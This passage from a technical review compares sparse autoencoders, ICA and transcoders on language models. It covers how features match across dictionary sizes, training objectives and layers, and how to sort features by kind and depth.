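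Those unmatched features could contain information that the small SAE lacks, or they could describe the same information in a different way. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, tested this by moving single features from one SAE to another. If feature j comes from the large SAE, with strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ, the small SAE's reconstruction becomes

x̂ = x̂(small) + zⱼ dⱼ.

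If the reconstruction error falls, the new feature has added something the small SAE missed. If the error rises, the feature has duplicated activity that the small SAE already reconstructed.

They did this for all 1,536 features of one GPT-2 SAE, inserting each of them separately into an SAE with 768 features:

| Best decoder cosine with the small SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
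| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature in the large SAE is active on "make sure". The closest feature in the small SAE is for words such as "suggest" and "note", and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.35. When the "make sure" feature is active, the small SAE's error rises by 0.59 and the large SAE's by 0.29. By contrast, a feature for the word "with" and its counterpart in the small SAE have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

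The cosine correctly predicts whether the error falls or rises for 80 percent of the features. Most of its mistakes are features that pass the usual match threshold of 0.7 but still reduce the error. This happens for 281 of the 879 features that pass, so a count of shared features at this threshold can include many that add information. Bussmann and Leask themselves call the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

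Inserting all 657 novel features at once reduced the small SAE's error by almost 10 percent. The full SAE, with 1,536 features, has about 18 percent less error than the small one, so the novel features provide roughly half of the improvement. However, a combined SAE of this kind with 1,425 features had 53 active per token, compared with about 40 for the ordinary SAE with 1,536.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, extended the method to eight GPT-2 SAEs with up to 98,304 features and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They swapped the reconstruction features in groups to avoid counting anything twice. To form the groups, they linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity passed the threshold, then replaced each connected group in the small SAE with the corresponding group from the large one. They could move step by step from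 a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by first adding the novel features and then swapping the groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

For Gemma, the threshold had to be lowered from 0.7 to 0.4, so a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would count as related in Gemma but not in the other model. A threshold chosen for one study may therefore not suit another.

### Whether larger dictionaries contain more basic features

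Leask and colleagues used these results to test for "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features. Novel features show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The reconstruction features raise doubts about indivisibility, because some resemble several features of the small SAE at once.

One example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two active features for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even if the model treats colour and shape as independent.

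A matching threshold of 0.7 may miss such combinations, because an equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. Both "blue" and "square" would then count as kept in the large SAE, although it had merged them.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximates each of these directions as a sum of a few of its own. For example, it decomposed a feature for Einstein into directions including ones for scientists, Germany and prominent people. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of smaller ordinary SAEs, as expected if large dictionaries contain combinations of features that small ones contain separately.

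This is good evidence that the directions share parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" from them. A meta-SAE is trained to find a sparse decomposition whether or not the model uses one. The direction for Einstein could instead be a unit of its own that lies close to the directions for scientists and Germans because the model processes related concepts similarly.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, since they found that most features of a 4,096-entry SAE persisted in all the larger ones they tried. The two findings are compatible because a larger SAE can retain most of a small SAE's features and still fill much of the remaining space with combinations.

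Comparisons between methods therefore need dictionaries of equal size, or at least a small SAE as a control for a method with few components.

### SAEs trained on the model's output

A larger change is to keep the SAE's architecture and train it for a different purpose. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three objectives on GPT-2 small, all with an L1 penalty:

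- A local SAE reconstructs the activation, as usual.
- An end-to-end SAE has no reconstruction term. Its output replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs as normal, and training penalises the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones.
- A downstream SAE does the same, but training also penalises reconstruction errors in all later layers.

An end-to-end SAE could produce the right predictions through a computation the model doesn't normally use, and its errors in later layers were much larger than a local SAE's. The downstream SAE addresses this weakness, and its errors in those layers were similar to the local SAE's.

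For a detailed comparison at layer 6, Braun and colleagues chose three SAEs that damaged the model's predictions about equally. Each began with 46,080 dictionary entries.

| SAE | Active features per token | Features still alive | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The downstream SAE does slightly less damage with about half as many active features, so the local SAE must use some of its features on activity that matters little for the output. Braun and colleagues identified one such direction at layer 10, which the local SAE reconstructed faithfully but the downstream SAE did not. The local SAE's features were also closer to their neighbours within the same dictionary, with an average cosine similarity 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE and 0.17 higher than in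 the end-to-end SAE, which suggests that the local SAE splits features more finely.

When features were matched between SAEs, the end-to-end dictionary had little in common with the local one. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also had little in common with each other, so the difference in objective may not explain the mismatch. Many different dictionaries evidently produce similar predictions, and we learn almost nothing more from the low match with the local SAE.

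The downstream SAE is more informative because its features, like the local SAE's, were similar across seeds. Its features fell into two groups when matched to the local SAE's, one with close counterparts and the other with very different directions. Neither method varies this much between its own runs, so the second group is some of the better evidence that changing the objective changes the features.

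The objective may not be the only cause, because the SAEs also differ in sparsity. The local SAE has almost twice as many active features per token, and in the TopK comparison, changing sparsity alone lowered the overlap. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active features would separate the effect of sparsity from that of the objective.

The downstream SAEs learned different directions from the local SAEs, but their features were no less interpretable. At equal sparsity, the two kinds of SAE did not differ in automatic interpretability scores. When both damaged the model's predictions equally, the downstream features scored higher in layers 2 and 6 and about the same in layer 10. The main drawback of training SAEs on the model's output was that it took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

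### How close ICA directions come to SAE directions

ICA has no reconstruction or sparsity term. *ICA Lens* compares it with public SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The paper fits ICA to a million residual-stream activations per layer, then finds the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to each ICA component's writing direction.

There is some reason to expect SAE and ICA features to overlap. When activations were projected onto SAE decoder directions, the distributions of scores were further from a bell curve than those for random directions, though less so than those for ICA. SAEs thus find some of the non-bell-curve structure that ICA looks for, even though they aren't trained to find it. The comparison is slightly biased against SAEs because it uses ICA's reading directions but the SAEs' writing (decoder) directions.

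Most components had a moderately similar SAE direction. The median hardly changed with depth, and each model also had some components with much weaker or stronger matches. Out of 50 randomly sampled components per model, the team reports the ones with the lowest, median and highest best-match cosine:

| Model | ICA component | Best cosine | Rank of the SAE feature on the component's top token | Excess kurtosis |
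|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The word "water" | 0.10 | Inactive | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 | The word "after" | 0.44 | 1 | 298 |
| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 | 18 |
| Gemma | "71" in a contract number | 0.09 | Inactive | 0.5 |
| Gemma | Accusations of bad behaviour | 0.43 | 33 | 4.3 |
| Gemma | Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen | A certain name | 0.08 | Inactive | 1.0 |
| Qwen | Study protocols | 0.42 | 1 | 46 |
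| Qwen | "Either/or" constructions | 0.68 | 3 | 5.0 |

A rank of 1 means that the matched SAE feature was the most active of all SAE features on the token where the ICA component was strongest.

At a threshold of 0.7, none of the sampled Qwen components would count as shared, and neither would more than half of those in the other two models. This is despite the search favouring ICA, since each component is matched against a much larger dictionary. Nearly nine in ten features from a small SAE had a match in a larger SAE. The team didn't fit a second SAE or a second ICA as a baseline, but a new seed alone seems unlikely to explain such a difference.

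### The weakest and middling matches

The weakest matches are no better than chance. For GPT-2, the numbering of the SAE features suggests a dictionary of 32,768, which gives a chance level of about 0.16, while the "water" component has a cosine of 0.10. For Gemma, with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 SAE features, the chance level is about 0.09, the same as the weakest match. For Qwen, the chance level is also about 0.09, assuming 2,048 dimensions and a dictionary of similar size, and the weakest match is 0.08.

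A match can be worse than chance because an SAE concentrates its dictionary where activations vary most, and a component may lie outside that region.

Two of the three ICA components with the weakest matches look more like leftovers than features that only ICA finds. Their excess kurtosis is 0.5 and 1.0, close to the value of 0 for a bell curve, so ICA found almost nothing unusual along these directions. The human annotator also had low confidence in both labels. When ICA is run on a layer at full size, it has to return one component per dimension, including some for directions where little of interest remains.

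The "water" component, by contrast, has a clear label, which a second annotator supported by testing it on new prompts. The SAE may well have a "water" feature that points in another direction, but the test would have missed it because it checked only the SAE feature with the closest direction. Correlating the component's scores with the activations of every SAE feature would show whether such a feature exists.

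The median matches are almost three times the chance level in GPT-2 and nearly five times in the other two models. However, the cosine can be a poor measure of what a feature responds to. The "after" component and its SAE partner are 64 degrees apart, but both seem to detect the same word, because the partner was the SAE's most active feature on the token where the component was strongest.

One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. ICA can't return more components than dimensions, so it would have to blend features. A component may then respond most strongly to one feature while its direction includes parts of others. Differences in text and scaling between ICA and the public SAEs could reduce the cosine similarity further.

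Labels don't easily solve the problem, because two features can have different labels and respond to the same texts. A public database labels the SAE partner of the ICA component labelled "female-centred narrative" as a feature for affirmation and encouragement. To show that the ICA label fits better, the team tested the SAE feature on three sentences. It scored 99.5 on "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese", 77.0 when the subject was male, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. Changing the topics lowered the score more than changing the pronoun did, so the new label is probably incomplete too.

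### Broad and local responses

*ICA Lens* also compares how the two methods respond across a sentence. In one GPT-2 example, the sentence describes a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. The team selected the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature for every token, then plotted all the selections over the whole sentence.

The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, whereas several ICA components rose and fell over longer stretches. One component labelled "financial" became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", but remained close to zero in a sentence about a library. Another responded to the idea of going somewhere for a purpose, and was strongest near "to study" in "arrived at the library to study".

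Some of this contrast comes from how the methods calculate strengths. Only the SAE sets weak strengths to zero, so weak activity on neighbouring words disappears from its half of the plot. The selection also favours local SAE features. It would leave out a broad finance feature that was moderately active on all five words if a narrower feature was stronger on each of them.

A fairer test would apply the same cutoff to both methods, for instance by keeping only the strongest few ICA components on each token, or compare ICA scores with the SAE's values before the cutoff. The example shows that ICA can follow a topic across several words, but without such a test it doesn't show that SAEs lack features for such topics. It also doesn't show that ICA components are generally broad, because the components furthest from a bell curve usually need little context.

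### ICA and SAEs on the same benchmarks

The team then used two tasks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, to test whether the features are useful. Both tasks limit the number of features a method may use.

In sparse probing, the benchmark selects the k features that best separate texts with a given property, such as news reports on world affairs, from other texts. It then trains a classifier on those features alone. The team used eight datasets and two layers per model, and split every ICA component into a positive and a negative half. ICA performed about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also did better than ITDA, another method that builds a dictionary with little training.

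ICA's smaller dictionary might explain why it performs about as well as the SAEs, since each feature must carry more information. However, Matryoshka SAEs with smaller dictionaries, which were available for layer 12 of Gemma, scored below ICA there, so a small dictionary isn't enough by itself to match ICA's result.

In targeted probe perturbation, the benchmark removes the N features most closely associated with one class. It then measures how much the removal degrades the classifier for that class and the classifiers for other classes. A method scores well if removing its features damages the intended classifier and leaves the others intact.

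| Budget | Result of removing the features |
|---|---|
| Small to medium N | ICA beats the public SAEs in all three models, with a strong intended effect and little side effect |
| Large N | The SAEs catch up and in some cases overtake ICA |

Dictionary size may explain why the results change with the budget. Removing 100 components removes 13 percent of a full ICA basis for GPT-2, but only 0.3 percent of an SAE with 32,768 features. If an SAE divides "world affairs" into hundreds of narrow features, a small budget removes only a fraction of them, while one broad ICA component might include most of the same information. The two methods could then get very different scores even if they captured the same content.

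*ICA Lens* advises against relying on the perturbation test alone, because a 2026 audit of SAEBench found it sensitive to the benchmark's settings. The better-supported conclusion is that ICA deserves more attention than it has had. Cunningham and colleagues used an unoptimised ICA program as a baseline in 2023. In *ICA Lens*, an ordinary fit, using a million raw activations and the standard stopping rule, converged in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers, compared with 10 when the activations were rescaled and the rule was more lenient. Earlier reports that ICA performed poorly may partly reflect failed fits.

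### Transcoders and SAEs on the same MLP

Most published comparisons of transcoders with SAEs also rely on scores. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs on the outputs of MLP layers and transcoders to predict those outputs from the inputs. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path:

T(x) = D · TopK(W x + b) + S x + c,

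where S is an ordinary matrix. The linear path can account for whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is a simple linear function of its input, which leaves the sparse features free to represent the rest.

Interpretability was measured by how accurately a language model's description of a feature predicted whether a text would activate it, for about 500 features per dictionary. Half of the test texts activated the feature, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

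| Model | Dictionary size | k | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
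| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The loss increase is how much worse the model's predictions become when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Skip transcoders do better on both measures in every row. The descriptions of their features also remained accurate for weaker activations, where SAE descriptions failed more often. The methods performed similarly on sparse probing and absorption.

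Ordinary transcoders, which lack the linear path, had a less clear advantage. On Pythia-160M, their descriptions were accurate 78.7 and 77.5 percent of the time, well above the SAEs, but they increased the loss by 1.23 and 1.46 percent, more than the SAEs did. The loss rose when k doubled, although extra features should lower it, so these runs may have trained poorly. The results therefore don't settle, for ordinary transcoders, the conflict over accuracy that Shi and colleagues describe.

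### Why better scores don't show different features

Paulo and colleagues compared average scores and did not match features between the two methods. The averages can't show that transcoders find different, more meaningful features. Suppose an SAE and a transcoder share 80 of every 100 features, and descriptions of the shared features are 80 percent accurate. If accuracy on the other 20 were 45 percent for the SAE and 80 percent for the transcoder, the averages would be 73 and 80 percent. That gap is about as large as the one for Llama, even though the two dictionaries in this example share most of their features.

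Two matched features can also get different scores. An SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder could learn the same decoder direction, and so add the same thing to the activation, even though the SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output and the transcoder's encoder takes its input. If the transcoder's encoder separates the relevant texts from others more accurately, its feature will be easier to describe. Its higher score would then reflect better detection of the feature rather than a difference in what the feature represents.

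Equal scores also do not imply that the features are the same. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should have almost the same average score, even if they share less than half of their features. Similarly, Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with random weights scored close to trained ones.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that units with similar probing scores can respond to different things. The researchers tested whether single MLP neurons or transcoder features could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons achieved an average AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the transcoders did slightly better. In the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was active on the intended phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. A neuron can therefore help separate the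 texts in a test without specifically detecting the phrase.

### Counting matches between transcoders and neurons

The same study matches transcoder features with neurons one by one. A feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis, with the reading and writing directions of the same neuron. Each neuron counts as two candidates, one for positive and one for negative activity. The researchers applied this to TopK transcoders of increasing size at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and also checked which features recurred with another seed:

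| Dictionary size | Neuron features | Share of the dictionary | Features that recur with another seed | Share of recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 25% | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 16% | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 9% | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 5% | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 1% | 22,000 | 48% |

The choice of denominator matters even more here than it did for SAEs of different sizes. Of the neurons in this layer, 78 percent had a match in the smallest transcoder and 93 percent had one in the largest, which has 256,000 features. But only one in a hundred of the largest transcoder's features matched a neuron.

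The matches show up in activity as well as direction. For the typical neuron feature, the neuron's activity alone predicts almost perfectly whether the feature is active (median AUC of at least 0.977), though the feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron.

The study repeats the training with another seed, so it can separate method-specific features from unstable ones. About 2,200 features in the smallest dictionary and about 11,500 in the largest recurred but matched no neuron. These are better candidates for something that transcoders find and neurons lack than the much larger number of features that appeared in only one run, though some may not recur in a third run.

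## Which kinds of feature turn up at which layer

A match rate doesn't measure what the unmatched features respond to. Suppose ICA and an SAE share 40 percent of their features at layer 3 and again at layer 10. The unmatched features could still respond mostly to single words at layer 3 and mostly to topics at layer 10. To see such a difference, researchers have to sort each method's features by layer and kind. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

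### Building the table

Researchers should choose the kinds before they look at any features. Otherwise they may end up with categories that suit whichever method they looked at first. Five kinds cover most of what existing studies describe, and each has a simple test:

- **Word form:** the feature responds to a particular word, word fragment or character, and still does when the surrounding text changes.
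- **Syntax:** it responds to a grammatical role or construction, and still does when other words fill the same role.
- **Topic:** it responds to many different words connected with one subject.
- **Position:** it responds to a place in the document, such as the opening, whatever the words are.
- **Long-range context:** it responds only if something much earlier in the text is present, such as a previous mention of the same name.

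Some features meet the criteria for two kinds, so researchers have to decide in advance which kind takes priority. For example, a feature for "than" responds to one word and also marks a comparison.

Labellers shouldn't know which method or layer a feature comes from. Even with the method's name hidden, they could recognise it from the scores, because ICA gives nearly every token a nonzero score while an SAE gives most tokens zero. Showing only each feature's twenty strongest examples, without the scores, would solve this. It also helps to run each method several times and list the features that recur separately from those that don't, because the SAE features that don't recur in GPT-2 respond to word fragments unusually often and are more common in earlier layers.

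Researchers can label a random sample of features instead of all of them. If a kind of feature makes up 20 percent of the total, a sample of 100 from each method and layer is enough to estimate that share to within about 8 points. Rare kinds need larger samples. If one feature in 200 tracks position, a sample of 100 has a 61 percent chance of containing no position features.

Syntactic features may also need to be counted in groups. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied nouns, verbs and other word classes at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier on the SAE's features for each class and ranked the features by how strongly they supported that class. They then counted how many of the top features were needed for at least one to be active on 95 percent of the words in the class. The classifiers recognised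 most classes well, but the classes corresponded to groups of features, not to single ones. The groups varied a lot in size, and those for related classes overlapped. A labeller who looks at features one at a time might therefore find no "noun feature" in a dictionary whose features together identify nouns well.

### When counts and shares disagree

The numbers in the following table are invented. The table covers two methods, ICA and an SAE, at an early and a late layer of one model. ICA failed to converge at full size in the late layer, so it returned half as many components there as in the early layer. The SAE has fewer live features in the early layer than in the late one.

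| Kind (invented numbers) | ICA, early | ICA, late | SAE, early | SAE, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | 600 | 150 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Syntax | 200 | 100 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Topic | 80 | 125 | 600 | 4,600 |
| Position | 20 | 25 | 40 | 200 |
| Long-range context | 100 | 100 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

In the late layer, the SAE has twelve times as many long-range features as ICA, but they make up only 6 percent of its dictionary, compared with 20 percent of ICA's. The SAE's word-form features also increase with depth, from 6,000 to 10,000, while their share of the dictionary falls from 75 to 50 percent. The count shows how many long-range features a method can extract. The share is better for describing which kinds of feature a method tends to extract, or how a model changes with depth, because a larger dictionary doesn't by itself increase it.

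Feature splitting inflates the share of features that belong to a given kind. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features in layer 12 of one public Matryoshka SAE that activate specifically on the word "the". These features would count as 15 word-form features, although another method might cover the same word with one.

Weighting by how often features fire reduces this problem. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, then

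weighted share of a kind = (sum of pᵢ over the features of that kind) / (sum of pᵢ over all features).

If features are weighted by how often they are active, fifteen features that divide the occurrences of "the" among themselves count about as much as one feature that covers them all. The weighting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the late layer of the hypothetical SAE, each word-form feature is active on 0.05 percent of tokens and each long-range feature on 1 percent. An average token then has 5 active word-form features and 12 active long-range ones, although the dictionary contains eight times as many word-form features. ICA scores are rarely exactly zero, so researchers would have to count only the strongest components on each token, for example the top 40.

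### How much text a component needs

A labeller's judgement of whether a feature is local or broad can be subjective. *ICA Lens* replaces part of this judgement with a measurement, the effective receptive field (ERF), which is the amount of text a component needs before it activates. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the token with the component's strongest score, and collect all tokens where the score has the same sign and is more than half as strong. There are usually about 20.
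2. For each of these tokens, run the model on that token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to eleven.
3. Record the shortest length at which the component is again among the 15 strongest on that token, with its original sign. If no length works, record 11.
4. Average the recorded lengths.

A GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an ERF of 1.0, so it depends only on the word itself. Another GPT-2 component, for references to a spokesperson, has an ERF of 5.3, and a Gemma component for repeated identifiers with increasing numbers has an ERF of 9.2.

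In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, components that need only one token dominate the early layers, and components that need more context become more common with depth. The change is gradual, since early layers already contain some broad components and late layers still contain many that respond to single tokens. But the components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

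The ERF can't distinguish a component that needs 12 tokens from one that needs 500. The test is easier to pass in layers with fewer components, since 15 is 2 percent of a full GPT-2 basis of 768 but 4 percent of one with 384, so some differences between layers could come from how well ICA converged. Cutting the text also moves the token to the start of a document, which could itself turn some components on or off.

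### A random sample of ICA components

In *ICA Lens*, human annotators also labelled 50 randomly chosen components per model. They looked at each component's strongest examples, proposed a label, and wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate it. For example, a layer 10 component in GPT-2 labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence advising when to fight a dragon, and ranked first among all components on the target word. On a version about leaving before dinner, it scored 0.16 and ranked 634th.

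The annotators could label 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. But the second expert saw the original labels, which may have made agreement more likely.

The published list gives the layer and kind of every component, so we can sort them by depth. The following table divides each model into thirds and leaves out five components from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. "Global" means a genre or subject that covers a whole document.

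| Kind | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, letter or other surface form | 35 (63%) | 12 (32%) | 14 (27%) |
| Phrase | 11 (20%) | 12 (32%) | 10 (20%) |
| Sentence structure or sentence topic | 3 (5%) | 9 (24%) | 8 (16%) |
| Global | 0 | 3 (8%) | 12 (24%) |
| Long-range, conditional or position | 3 (5%) | 2 (5%) | 4 (8%) |
| Unclear | 4 (7%) | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 56 | 38 | 51 |

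The drop in word and form components from 63 to 27 percent and the rise in global components from none to 12 are both too large to be due to chance in sampling. There are too few long-range components to show any trend. However, the annotators knew which layer they were looking at and checked each component's ERF before choosing a label, so the ERF and the labels aren't independent evidence of the same trend.

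Surface features still appear in deep layers. *ICA Lens* followed the word "bank" through all three models. For some occurrences of the word, a component for the letter B was still among the five strongest at layer 18 of Gemma and layer 21 of Qwen, alongside components for things like payments and storytelling.

### Features for particular languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) provide the best count of a single kind of SAE feature, language-specific features, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used texts in 15 languages and public TopK SAEs with 131,072 features for each of the 16 MLPs in Llama 3.2 1B, about two million in all. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the texts in that language, and less than half as active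 in every other language.

Only 540 features passed, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, but those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues see this as support for an existing theory that early layers convert text in any language into a common representation and late layers convert it back. The trend was similar in Gemma 2, although the SAEs for that model had processed mainly English text.

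The total of 540 depends heavily on the filter. A feature for a rare Turkish suffix is specific to Turkish but fails the filter because it is active too rarely. The filter selects features that respond to a language in general, and these make up a larger share of the active features than their number suggests. The average feature in these SAEs is active on about 0.024 percent of tokens (32 out of 131,072), while each language feature is active at least 400 times as often in its own language. If the 540 were evenly divided, each language would have 36, or 0.002 percent of all the features, but those 36 would account for at least 0.7 percent of the features active on a typical token in that language.

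Andrylie and colleagues also looked for individual neurons specific to one language and found a similar distribution over the layers, which is some evidence that the depth of language-specific features is a property of the model. This comparison comes closest to completing a row of the table, because it covers one kind of feature at every layer with two methods.

Other frequent features also change with depth. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) classifies SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens. The classes include features that track position or part of speech, promote words beginning with a certain letter, or reconstruct a principal component. The paper reports mainly structural features in early layers, semantic ones in the middle and features tied to the model's output in the last layers. Few features are this frequent, but they would dominate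 any table that weights features by how often they fire.

### A dictionary in which kind and layer don't line up

The ICA audit and the language counts fit the common view that early layers handle words and later ones handle meaning. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *ScopeSAE* that doesn't fit this view. They trained one SAE on several layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For each token, their method estimates how sensitive the model's next-token prediction is to the activation at each of layers 3 to 11. It then gives the SAE only the activation from the most important layer.

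GPT-4o sorted 100 of the resulting features into four kinds by their strongest examples, without using the layer. The researchers then checked which layers those examples came from:

| Kind | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| One concept in different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context or relation, such as contrast | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
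| Punctuation, numbers, function words, noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens, for comparison | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

Concepts and relations come mostly from the shallowest layers, though one might expect them in deep ones, and punctuation and numbers tend to come from deep layers. The comparison row, taken from the study's separate count of selected layers, rules out the explanation that the method tends to select shallow layers for every kind of feature.

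Zeng and colleagues don't take this as evidence against the common view, because their method selects the layer that matters most for the next prediction, which may not be the layer that represents a concept most strongly. The choice of layer also depends on the selection rule. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns to choose layers for good reconstruction, took 99.4 percent of its activations from layer 3 of the same model, so the same table for RouteSAE would put almost every kind of feature at that layer.

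The categories may also explain some of the mismatch. One of the "relation" features responds to "than", "above", "compared" and "over", and another to "but", "however" and "yet". A network can recognise these words without using any context, so such features don't require a deep layer. Their ERFs, as defined in *ICA Lens*, would probably be close to 1.

The row for relations may also represent very few features. In a validation sample of 100 features, GPT-4o assigned only 6 to this kind. For 87 percent of the features in the main sample, all the examples came from a single layer. The feature for "but" and "however" has 64 examples, all from layer 6, and could account for most of the 22.3 percent in the middle column. The validation also shows only that people and GPT-4o assigned similar numbers of features to each kind, not that they agreed about individual features.

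### Following a feature from layer to layer

Counts from separate layers don't show whether a later layer keeps an earlier layer's features or replaces them. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared public SAEs, each with 24,576 features, for neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer.

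A feature counted as passed through if some feature in the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By this definition, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the fraction rose to 80 percent in later layers. The threshold is strict, since even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't count as a match. Some of the turnover probably comes from randomness in SAE training, and comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer in the same way would show how much.

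Balcells and colleagues tested another explanation, that a missing feature is still present in the next layer but that layer's SAE fails to reconstruct it. They measured the part of the activation that the SAE left unexplained along the missing feature's direction and found no sign of the missing features. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. This fits cases where a feature becomes more specialised. For example, a layer 2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature in layer 4 responds only to evidence in court.

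A feature for panic persists from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between adjacent layers. But its automatically generated labels change from "Terms related to panic and anxiety" in layer 0 to "instances of the word 'panic'" in layer 2 and a sense of urgency or crisis in layer 4. Someone who sorted these labels by kind would record a topic, then a word form, then a topic again, although the feature hardly changed. Linking the features across layers first, then giving each chain one label, would avoid this error.

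*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches whole dictionaries instead. It looks for the one-to-one pairing of features in two layers that makes their encoder and decoder vectors as similar as possible. To connect distant layers, it chains together the pairings between successive layers. Balagansky and colleagues expect these matches to become less accurate with distance. If 90 percent of pairings were correct at every step, only about 21 percent of chains across 16 layers would be free of errors. As a check, they had a language model compare the published descriptions of features along 100 chains and rate them as the same, possibly the same, or different.

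Paulo and Belrose suspect that these Gemma 2 matches depend on the random seed that all Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly share. A shared seed gives the SAE for each layer the same starting directions. If training turns two features away from a common starting direction until each has a cosine of 0.85 with it, and the turns are unrelated, the features still have a cosine of about 0.72 with each other. They would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even though their similarity came only from the shared start. The residual stream does carry directions from layer to layer, so some of the matches are probably real, but finding out how many would require SAEs trained with a different seed for each layer. This problem affects only matches between layers, not counts made separately in each layer, such as those of language features in Gemma 2.

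### Comparing counts from different studies

These counts use different sets of categories, so the same feature can be classified differently across studies. *ICA Lens* labels a "than" component in GPT-2 as a phrase, while ScopeSAE's rubric classifies comparison as a relation. *ICA Lens* also classifies a component for Turkish at layer 24 of Gemma as global, but its ERF is only 1.2 because a single Turkish word is usually enough to identify the language. It would be one of the most local components in its layer if classified by ERF.

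The studies also differ in which part of the network they analyze. *ICA Lens* and Balcells and colleagues use the residual stream, whereas the language counts for Llama come from MLP outputs. A feature that the MLP in layer 3 adds to the residual stream could therefore be counted at every later layer in a residual stream study, but only once in a study of MLP outputs.

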